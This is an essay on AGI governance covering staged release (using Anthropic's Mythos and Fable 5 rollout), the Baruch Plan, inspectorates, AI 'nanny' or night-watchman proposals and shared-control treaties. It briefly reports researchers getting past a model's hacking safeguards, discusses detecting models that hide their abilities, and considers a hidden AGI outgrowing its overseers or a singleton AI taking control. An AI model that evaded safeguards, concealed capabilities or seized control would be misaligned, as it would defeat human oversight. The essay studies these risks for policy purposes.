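If a rival reproduces the AGI at month 6 and publishes the weights, attackers will be able to exploit the 360 flaws that are still open. These are 40% of the total, although two-thirds of the planned time has passed, because repairs go faster in the later months. Defenders will need another three months to fix them while attackers are at work.

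The rival's release also leaves the project little reason to keep its own AGI from the public until month 9. Waiting would no longer keep the capability from attackers, but it would still keep it from small companies that wanted help with repairs. The project would probably do better to open access early, at least for hacking, though it could still hold back skills that the rival's model lacked.

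A rival would undermine the staged release much less if it kept its weights private and filtered requests as carefully as the project does. Attackers would have a second set of weights to try to steal, and each developer might be tempted to relax its conditions for access to win customers. But defenders could still finish their repairs before everyone had access.

A holder that doesn't know when a rival will catch up has a reason to admit vetted users sooner. If they joined at month 1, only 240 flaws would be open at month 6. But vetting can fail, and an attacker who got through at month 1 would find 840 flaws open, compared with 720 at month 3.

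### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in stages, mainly because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company announced it on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company offered them up to $100 million in free usage and did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called this a "differential access program" in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

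In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. It said that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release.

One week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly this had happened. Only nine weeks had passed since April.

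The new model, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers, separate AI systems designed to detect dangerous requests. When a request concerned hacking, biology or chemistry, or seemed intended to copy the model's abilities, an older, weaker model answered it instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. The Glasswing partners could use the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

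So the general release gave the public most of the model's abilities while withholding the ones that had worried Anthropic in April. An AGI project could stage its release by subject in the same way, although the boundaries would be rough. In Anthropic's case, most biology and chemistry questions went to the weaker model, including those from scientists with no interest in weapons.

Anthropic opened this stage based partly on test results and partly on its own judgment. Outside hackers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, though AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial. But Anthropic required its safeguards to be strong enough to reliably prevent misuse, and it decided for itself whether they were. The last results may have arrived between 2 June and 9 June, but an outsider would find it hard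 to tell whether Anthropic acted on those results or for commercial reasons.

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

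The government lifted the controls on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in a post (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Nobody could have suspended the model like this if Anthropic had published its weights. The episode also suggests that "the holder's discretion" is a simplification, since the company could open a stage only as long as its government allowed it to.

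### What the defenders gained

Anthropic reported that by 22 May, it and its partners with early access had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious in those projects. They found that about 91% were real and 62% were serious.

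Fixing them was much slower. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, used a broader count and reported 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 disclosed findings, or about 6%. Many reports were recent, and some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so these figures understate the progress. Still, several maintainers said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

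Attackers who obtained the model that day could have found most of those 530 flaws still open. Developers releasing AGI in stages should therefore measure how many repairs people have installed, since finding flaws a thousand times faster does little for a hospital that updates its computers once a year. AGI could write the repairs too, but someone has to check that a repair to a ventilator or a power station doesn't break something else.

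It's also unclear how much of the gain came from exclusive access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But they were spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

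Epoch AI was more confident that Mythos Preview had advanced at exploiting flaws, where it was about seven months ahead of the trend. This makes the restriction easier to justify. If older public models could already find most flaws, then keeping Mythos Preview private deprived ordinary defenders of fairly little, while it denied attackers the skill that had improved most. Defenders still lost something, because a model that can exploit a flaw can also prove that the flaw is real, which saves them time on false alarms.

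Within a month of an announcement in which Anthropic predicted a lead of six to 18 months over its rivals, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. The comparison was a little unfair because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before.

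OpenAI also restricted its model's hacking skills, so the near-match in April didn't make them available to everyone. Open-weight models set a more serious deadline because they trail at hacking by roughly half a year. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described a cautious way to reach more people before those models caught up. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and list flaws and suggested repairs, but they couldn't ask it to write an attack. By October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of direct access. Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body might be the ideal home for work like this, but in October it was still running the access program itself.

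### The Baruch Plan

Anthropic let others use its model but kept control of it. A staged handover is harder, because the holder must eventually give up control. The United States proposed such a handover in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

A State Department committee under Dean Acheson had asked consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to design a system of international control. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, did much of the thinking. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published that March, rejected a simple ban enforced by inspectors. A plant that makes fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have had to guess what each government intended.

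The report proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Governments could still do harmless work, such as medical research. If inspectors found a nationally owned enrichment plant, they would know at once that something was wrong. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals could still use the others.

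All this would happen in stages. The authority would begin with uranium supplies, and the United States would release its secrets gradually. The United States would also have to stop making bombs, but the report did not set a date for this.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. In his speech on 14 June, Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after an adequate system of control was working. The system had to include punishments that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of its taking effect. Controls would come later, and the veto would remain.

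Each order left one side exposed if the deal collapsed halfway. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have given up its own bomb project and let foreigners survey its uranium while the United States still had its bombs. If the Americans then found a reason to stop, they would have kept their monopoly, and the survey would have given them a list of targets. Under Gromyko's order, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. It could have built more, but it might have been racing a Soviet project it couldn't inspect.

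Smaller steps might have helped, with the United States giving up a few bombs each time inspectors gained access to more sites. But such a trade is hard to divide evenly, because half an arsenal can still destroy several cities, and inspectors who have seen half of a country still don't know what is in the rest.

On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none for the American approach, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote changed little, because the plan could not work without Soviet consent and the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

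The failure has several explanations. Acheson blamed Baruch's changes, especially the attack on the veto, which he thought would almost certainly make the Soviet Union refuse. The Soviet Union had few friends on the commission and could expect the authority's majority to be unfriendly too, so it had reason to value a veto.

But Stalin might have refused any version. He had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and his scientists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote. He also did not want foreign inspectors travelling around a closed country.

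The United States may not have wanted a deal very much either. It exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the negotiations, and in August Truman signed a law that stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, which gave anyone who believed him little reason to compromise.

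The best evidence is probably Stalin's bomb project, which suggests that changing the order of the steps would not have been enough by itself, though a government that merely distrusted the American promise would have started one too. An AGI holder that promised to hand over control at the final stage would meet the same distrust, and could make the same mistake as Groves about how long its lead would last. The Soviet bomb arrived four years after the first American one, before the plan's first stage had begun.

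### Always one stage behind

Suppose an AGI project keeps its promise to release each new capability a year after developing it. Outsiders will then always be a year behind. If the AGI's abilities double every year, the outsiders' systems will never be more than half as capable. In a war, a lawsuit or a stock market, even a slightly better system can win nearly everything, so a system half as capable might be worth very little.

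Being behind also makes people dependent on whoever decides when they may catch up. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A government waiting for the next version of an AGI might hesitate to criticise the holder. Foreign users of Fable 5 had even less influence, since a decision in Washington cut them off within days of the release. When access to Mythos 5 returned, it went first to a set of American organisations.

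A defender of staged release can reply that most of what people want from AGI doesn't depend on being first. A cancer drug works just as well in a country that gets it a year late. Toner's point about fixed capabilities is also good news for outsiders, because whatever level of AI a country needs to run its hospitals or secure its software will keep getting cheaper. On tasks where further improvement stops being useful, the followers will eventually catch up completely. Outsiders are also much better off with a year's delay than with a monopoly that releases nothing.

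Releasing the capability in stages is a good answer for medicine but a poor one for military power, where what matters is being ahead. A holder with a decisive advantage could cancel the next stage. To make staged release convincing for military power, the holder would have to give outsiders something it can't take back, such as a vote on later releases, or the weights of last year's AGI and enough chips to run it. Sharing the weights would be dangerous because nobody can recall them. But for the same reason, a country that had them would always have at least that model's capabilities, and nobody abroad could switch the model off.

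## Keeping only the safety functions

A country with its own copy of last year's AGI is safe from being cut off, but nobody can easily stop it from misusing that copy or training something more dangerous. A holder worried about this could give up most of its powers and keep only the job of watching for danger. It might sell its data centres to three companies, pass its medical research to universities and keep 2,000 inspectors. Inspection would then be a retained safety function, a narrow job that a central body keeps after its other powers end. Governments did something similar when they privatised Intelsat and left a small body to supervise it.

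If this worked, it would refute the fourth premise of the argument against dissolving the project, that only the monopoly can prevent a race or the spread of dangerous capabilities. But the body might need so much power to do its job that the monopoly would in effect continue.

### What the body would have to do

The jobs most worth keeping are probably inspecting compute, detecting prohibited training, testing new models and responding to emergencies. They make very different demands:

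| Function | Information | Authority | AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting compute | Where every large group of chips is and who owns it | To enter data centres and approve chip sales | Very little |
| Detecting prohibited training | What the chips are running, plus tips from staff and spies | To demand code and records, and to halt a training run | Enough to read code reliably |
| Testing models | Full access to each new model before release | To delay or forbid its use | Enough to notice a model hiding its abilities |
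| Responding to emergencies | Immediate warnings from developers and governments | To cut off power, or to call on police and armies | Perhaps as much as the AI it has to stop |

One of the most detailed designs for such a body comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The central body would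 have no army, and member states would enforce the treaty, starting with diplomacy and sanctions.

Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe, because after that inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. A body left behind by a successful AGI project would face this harder task from the start. The three successor companies would already have AGI, and inspectors would need to know whether the companies were using it for work such as drug design or to develop the AI that would replace it.

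A follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), lists 28 possible ways to check that nobody is doing banned research. An AI could read a company's code and tell inspectors only about violations, which would protect trade secrets. The inspectors would still have to make sure the company had submitted all its code and couldn't trick the AI. Auditors could work full-time inside the companies, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. The body could also pay informants. The US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010.

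Some of these functions could start before the project ended. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests setting up a verification team in a US national laboratory, outside the core AGI project, to develop ways of checking whether countries comply with limits on AI. Its staff would need less strict security clearance because their work wouldn't reveal how to build AGI, and they could cooperate with foreign researchers. American and Soviet scientists cooperated like this in 1988, when they tested ways to measure each other's nuclear explosions.

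Inside the project, an audit team would check that everyone followed the safety rules and look for dangers the rules had missed. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe before each major step, so that the people who wanted to go ahead weren't also judging the risk. Both teams would report to a board of technical experts with legal power to forbid a training run or the internal use of a model. The board would have no say over what the government used its AI for.

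Hastings-Woodhouse designed these teams for a running American project and left concentration of power outside the report's scope. But the design would make it easier to shrink the project later. The verification team would already have its own staff and premises, so it could keep working when the rest of the project closed. The audit team would have nothing to audit unless the successor companies were required to give it access.

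### A guardian with a short list of duties

Other proposals would give the remaining job to an AI. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" that would protect people from dangerous technology while they worked out how to create much smarter AI safely. The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose.

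The Nanny would have to hand over control within 200 years to a more intelligent AI, not to a human government. If people still didn't know how to make such an AI safe, Goertzel thought they could launch the Nanny again. If someone noticed a fatal flaw after the Nanny's launch, his answer was "Oops." The abstract of a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, allows for a Nanny that prevents superintelligence "eternally". Goertzel found the idea odious, though perhaps less so than the alternatives.

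The Nanny's duties also included helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, so its mandate was limited in time more than in scope. A guardian could do much less. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent AI, and it need not govern everything. An AI singleton might enforce a few basic conditions, such as security, so discreetly that people hardly noticed it in daily life.

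However, Bostrom's definition also requires a singleton to be able to defeat any threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton must therefore be powerful even if it chooses to do very little. It would be like a police force that investigates only murders but could defeat every army in the world. People would find its narrow role reassuring only as long as they were sure it would stick to it.

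A more recent proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025), borrows the idea of the night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft and otherwise mostly leaves them alone. Under this proposal, the leading powers would build a superintelligent AI to keep the peace between countries. The AI would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave ordinary crime to national police. It would also prevent anyone from building an equally powerful AI that wasn't aligned with it, either by blocking the training or by auditing the result.

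Unlike Goertzel's Nanny, the night watchman would keep improving itself. Neyman's reason is that a stronger watchman could safely let everyone else have stronger AI too. Other people's technology would then have no permanent limit, but they would never catch up with the watchman.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence, according to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*. If so, building a temporary guardian instead would save little work. The objection is less serious for a project whose AGI already does what its holder wants, but an AI that reliably follows current instructions might still not retire in 200 years as planned.

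### When inspectors can be weaker than the AI they regulate

How much authority the body needs depends largely on how many chips it takes to build a dangerous AI. If it takes 100,000 H100s or the equivalent, ordinary inspectors would probably be enough, because a site with that many chips would draw about 100 megawatts.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can usually spot a data centre a tenth of that size, because it still needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look strange on a small building. In one test, software that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. This is a single analysis, and intelligence agencies might do better, but a government trying hard to hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s might succeed.

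New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a monitored building, and would then need to search for hidden chips only once, when the system began. About 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can't be traced to a specific company, and perhaps a million would still be missing after a serious search. An AGI project that had enforced a monopoly would already have done much of this searching.

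In this case the inspectors can do their job without an AGI, using satellite photographs, factory records and the right to switch off the electricity. They stop the training before the prohibited AI exists, so it doesn't matter how clever it would have been. A body like this could be weaker than every company it regulates, so dissolving the rest of the project would actually transfer power.

However, the number of chips needed for a given job keeps falling as methods improve. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a job for 100,000 H100s would need about 11,000 after two years and 3,700 after three, which is below the size that satellites can reliably detect. After eight years it would need 15, and the draft treaty wouldn't require anyone to declare them. AGIs working on better methods could make this happen sooner.

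### When small projects can hide

A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Scher reports that about half of the new methods behind two major AI models each took fewer than eight H100s to develop, which is too few to find reliably. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project might eventually need more chips and become easier to notice. But an AGI that could predict which ideas would work might not need the large experiments.

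If a group trained an AGI on 1,000 hidden chips, the inspectors would have to rely on informants and spies. If those failed, the inspectors might learn about the AGI only when it broke into a bank or helped someone make a pathogen. They would then need their own AI to recognise the AGI's work, block its attacks and locate its computers. If the hidden AGI had improved itself until it was smarter than their AI, they might not notice anything.

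When asked how the Nanny would recognise and stop a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel replied that people should imagine a very intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. This answer works only if the supervisor stays far smarter than what it supervises. The body would therefore have to own the strongest AI in the world and keep everyone else, including the three successor companies, from matching it. The holder would still have its decisive advantage after giving away its hospitals and laboratories.

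It might not have to be quite that strong. If the hidden group has 1,000 chips and the legal companies have ten million, the companies can run 10,000 copies of an equally good AGI for every copy the group can run. That might be enough to find the group's computers and repair the damage from its attacks. The body could then call on the companies and governments in an emergency, and wouldn't need to own a superior AI itself.

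This works only if the hidden AGI needs a lot of computing power to improve and defence isn't much harder than attack. The second condition is doubtful for engineered pathogens. If one small, hidden AGI could cause an irreversible disaster, the body would have to prevent every such project from starting. That would probably require either very intrusive surveillance or far better AI than anyone else had.

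### Inspectors without weapons and armed enforcers

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Its inspectors are unarmed and can't force their way into a building. When a country refuses to cooperate, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do. In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspicious sites. The agency reported the refusal to the Council, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

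An unarmed inspectorate can't take over the world, which is a large advantage for a body meant to give up power. But governments may have much less than 13 years to respond to a secret AGI. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it. But that decision would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The treaty banning chemical weapons forbids members from refusing a short-notice inspection, but Scher and colleagues note that no country has ever used this rule.

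Neyman's night watchman would act by itself. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the invasion couldn't succeed. If Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy the weapons without hurting anyone. Doing this would require an enormous lead. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if AI improves fairly slowly, stopping everyone else from building AGI would be "risky or bloody". An enforcer strong enough to avoid bloodshed would also be the hardest to remove if it went wrong. Bostrom points out that when an ordinary government becomes tyrannical, its citizens may be able to leave, and other countries may overtake it or intervene, whereas under a bad singleton there would be nowhere to go and nobody to intervene.

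Controls built into chips might let the inspectorate stop a prohibited project without soldiers. Hastings-Woodhouse describes proposals for chips that work only while they have a valid licence, which the inspectorate could refuse to renew. This would not stop projects from using older chips without the controls. If every hospital, bank and army ran on licensed chips, an agency that could switch them all off would have most of the power of an armed enforcer.

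### Keeping the job small

Neyman's list of duties shows how easily a narrow mandate grows. Besides keeping the peace, the night watchman would stop countries from claiming parts of space too early and from using "underhanded negotiation tactics" such as extortion. One commenter objected that countries wouldn't accept these extra duties, and that most negotiation is underhanded in some sense. Even keeping the peace, the central task, is hard to define, and Neyman accepts that the rules might need an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan because China might not agree otherwise.

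As dangerous training needed fewer chips, even an honest inspectorate would have to expand its inspections from huge data centres to small offices and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would slow the trend by banning some AI research, but inspectors would then have to monitor scientists' research too. An inspectorate that refused all new powers would become useless within a few years if the trend continued, but it might survive anyway, much as two laboratories still keep smallpox virus for research more than 40 years after its eradication.

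Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would share the habits of large human bureaucracies, including the tendency to expand their own powers. An AI with fixed goals might not seek a bigger budget, but people couldn't correct a mistake in those goals. If people can change the goals, whoever controls the changes may be tempted to give the AI more functions.

One safeguard is to divide authority. Neyman suggests that one AI could propose an action, another could check that it followed the rules, and a third could carry it out. Or the United States and China could each build a watchman and have the two oversee each other, although Neyman leaves open how they would settle a disagreement. The draft treaty applies the same principle to people. Its technical chief could tighten the limits immediately if waiting was dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries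 approved it.

Divided authority prevents abuse, but it also prevents some justified action. Suppose each of two authorities approves 90% of justified raids and 20% of unjustified ones. If a raid needs approval from both and they decide independently, only 4% of unjustified raids go ahead, but the share of justified raids that go ahead also falls, to 81%. If both authorities rely on the same AI for advice, they will often make the same mistakes, and the second approval will add much less protection.

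Published rules would help outsiders notice when the body exceeded its mandate. Neyman wants the major powers to agree in writing on the watchman's duties and to check during its training that nobody has given it a hidden loyalty. The duties can be public while some inspection methods stay secret. If inspectors announced that they couldn't find sites below 10 megawatts, for example, cheats would build 9-megawatt sites.

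Outside reviewers could check the body's conduct, as Hastings-Woodhouse's auditors would for a running project. They would need access to its AI and enough expertise to understand what they saw, and few people know both auditing and AI. They would also need someone to act on their findings. If governments and the successor companies had most of the world's chips and AI as good as the body's own, they could cut its funding or shut it down. But if the body had to stay stronger than all of them to catch hidden projects, it could ignore even a devastating report.

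## Sharing control and benefits without copying the capability

A holder could also leave the project whole and change who gives it orders. Two countries can share a hydroelectric dam by voting on how much water to release and splitting the revenue, without building a second dam. If governments shared an AGI project this way, its weights would stay in one secured system, so no successor projects would race each other and terrorists could not download the weights. This would avoid both monopoly and proliferation, as long as the votes really decided what the AGI did.

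MacAskill's draft treaty, which Forethought published in January 2026, is detailed enough to test this. He wrote it to set up a new project, but a holder that already had AGI could adopt the same rules as a form of handover.

### Who would join

The treaty's nine founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other governments could buy in later, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion. MacAskill would invite China, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founders, despite its chip factories, to make China more likely to accept.

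Members would need the project's permission to train any AI with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a thousand times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. They would also have to let inspectors check that they weren't training the AI to automate AI research. Each country that had invested more than 1% of the project's capital would have a seat on the board.

Less than a tenth of the world's people live in the founding countries. MacAskill accepts that this is unjust to everyone else, but he doubts that the United States would agree to less influence.

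### Who could pass or block a decision

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold a combined 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be sold in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, and most decisions would need a simple majority.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the AGI, what limits to put on the principles it follows, when to deploy a model, whether to release the weights and whether to amend the treaty. According to MacAskill's summary, two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) must also agree. This rule makes a large difference, but the draft treaty's text omits it.

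| Decision | Who can pass it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The US alone | The US alone |
| Major, without the founder rule | The US and others with 14.7% of the votes | The US alone, or others with more than 33.3% |
| Major, with the founder rule | The US and others with 14.7%, including at least five founders | The US alone, any four founders, or others with more than 33.3% |

The other members could only advise on ordinary decisions. The United States and the other eight founders would have 67% of the votes on major ones, just over the two-thirds required, so the rest of the world couldn't stop them even if it voted together. Without the founder rule, the United States could also ignore its fellow founders. If China had bought 15% of the equity, for example, the two countries could publish the weights even if every other member objected. The rule would let any four founders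 prevent this, even if together they held only 7.5% of the equity.

These figures assume that every share carries a vote, but companies' shares don't, and it is unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing does. If members counted only the shares that could vote, the American position would be stronger:

| Shares that carry votes | US share of the votes |
|---|---|
| All of them | 52% |
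| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 58% |
| All except the 23% for sale, because companies bought it or nobody has yet | 68% |
| Only the founders' | 78% |

In the last two cases the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself, and only the founder rule would limit it. MacAskill probably doesn't intend this, since his summary gives the United States 52% of both the votes and the equity. The treaty could prevent it by fixing the American vote at 52% whatever anyone else buys.

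The list of major decisions also omits how the project uses its AI internally, although it covers when to deploy a model. A simple majority might therefore be enough to set a million copies of the AI to work on weapons research, in which case the United States could order this by itself.

The rules protect outsiders better from the project ending recklessly than from it never ending. Publishing the weights and passing the technology to private companies are both major decisions, so if its share of the vote stayed at 52%, the United States couldn't do either alone, but it could stop the others from doing so. If an American government liked the project as it was, only a time limit on the treaty's interim arrangements would force it to act.

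### What non-members would get

A country could be in good standing without joining. It would have to show that it hadn't trained an AI above the limit without permission, and refrain from cyberattacks and other aggression against members. In return it would get a share of the profits, access to some of the models through an API, and the right to trade in products developed by AI. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty and to give each country a fair share of newly valuable resources. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

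Countries split half of the 10% stake equally and the other half by population. Suppose the project makes $1 trillion a year, and 200 countries with a total of eight billion people are in good standing. A country of 200 million would get $1.5 billion, or $7.50 per person. A country of 400,000 would get about $250 million, or more than $600 per person. The American stake would be worth about $1,500 per American. These payments wouldn't replace anyone's wages, though an AGI that did most of the world's work could earn far more than $1 trillion.

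Non-members would have money but almost no control. Even India's automatic stake would be only about 0.9%, so no non-member could reach the 1% needed for a board seat without buying more. The members would also decide who was in good standing. Because this is a major decision, the United States could indefinitely keep out a country that had lost its standing if regaining it required a vote. A small country could do little if the project broke its promise about sovereignty, because the project would have the AGI.

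### Selling shares to everyone

The treaty gives governments control. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) instead proposes letting anyone buy a stake. In one version, a single American company, AGI Corp, sells shares to people, pension funds and governments worldwide. Even America's rivals could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The US government could still forbid unsafe products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company.

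Bostrom's main reason for proposing this model is that courts and investors have long experience with property rights, whereas nobody has tested a governing body designed for AGI. Rich and powerful shareholders would also have a personal reason to oppose a government that tried to seize the company. He describes the model as close to what already exists and says his conviction in proposing it is not very strong.

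He argues that it would be fairer than a national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who don't live in the United States. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. The coefficient is about 0.96 for a project that all Americans own equally, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares.

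But votes could be much more concentrated than shares. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares, for example one with a single vote per share and another with 1,000. If 99% of the shares were in the first class and 1% in the second, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. A poor country would also get no stake unless it bought one or a charity bought one for it, whereas MacAskill's treaty would give it one automatically.

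Bostrom's model could also make the project harder to dissolve. To create a single company, the government might waive antitrust law and hold back the company's competitors. If a later government wanted to break the company up, millions of investors could lose their monopoly profits, and they could cite the promises that had persuaded them to invest. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. With several, there would be no monopoly to break up, but the companies might race each other.

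### Whether votes would bind whoever holds the machines

Half the computing power in the project MacAskill proposes would be on American territory. If the board voted against an American president, the president could send soldiers to the data centres. MacAskill would make this harder by dividing the encrypted weights among the founders and giving each of them access to shutdown switches, but he thinks the United States might not accept the switches.

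The other founders would have the most influence before the project succeeded. The Netherlands could refuse to sell it the machines that print advanced chips, and Japan or Germany could withhold other supplies. Once the project had superintelligence, it might be able to make all of these itself, and giving power back would then be its own choice, as Forethought points out.

The people sharing control might also have no time to vote. Bostrom compares fast AI development to a military campaign, in which commanders have to use their own judgement because events move too quickly for regulations. The faster the progress, the more would depend on the few people in charge. A board that met once a month could find that an AI had gone through several generations between meetings.

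Formal votes would still help. An engineer told to make the AGI obey one president could more easily refuse if the order plainly broke a treaty, and other countries would know at once that someone had broken it. These effects matter most while whoever controls the AGI still needs engineers and allies. Shared control therefore protects better against a gradual abuse of power than against a sudden seizure by someone who already has a decisive advantage.

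### Whether excluded countries would still race

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his treaty, didn't prevent competition. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival network, Intersputnik. Bostrom thinks countries such as China may pursue their own AGI even if they own many shares in the American company and trust the US government to respect their ownership. Receiving dividends won't make a government feel safe if it fears losing a war. He thinks investment might still make rival projects smaller or less urgent, and might persuade rivals to stop if racing became obviously suicidal.

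Under MacAskill's treaty, China would have to stop its largest training runs unless the project allowed them. It could then buy up to 23% of the equity, which isn't enough to block anything by itself. A veto over military uses would be more attractive, but the United States would probably refuse.

Payments to countries that stay out of the race may also be temporary. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader stops paying once the laggard can no longer threaten to race. Under MacAskill's treaty, countries that race would also lose AI-related trade, which would hurt Brazil more than China because China can make many of the products itself.

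In *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the proposal, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant about the idea. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. If he is right, there is less need for any monopoly, even one shared by many governments.

### Whether benefits carry the capability with them

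Sharing benefits could also help recipients develop the capability that the project was supposed to keep to itself. Governments have faced this problem for decades when sharing nuclear technology with each other for peaceful use.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a power reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance doesn't exist.

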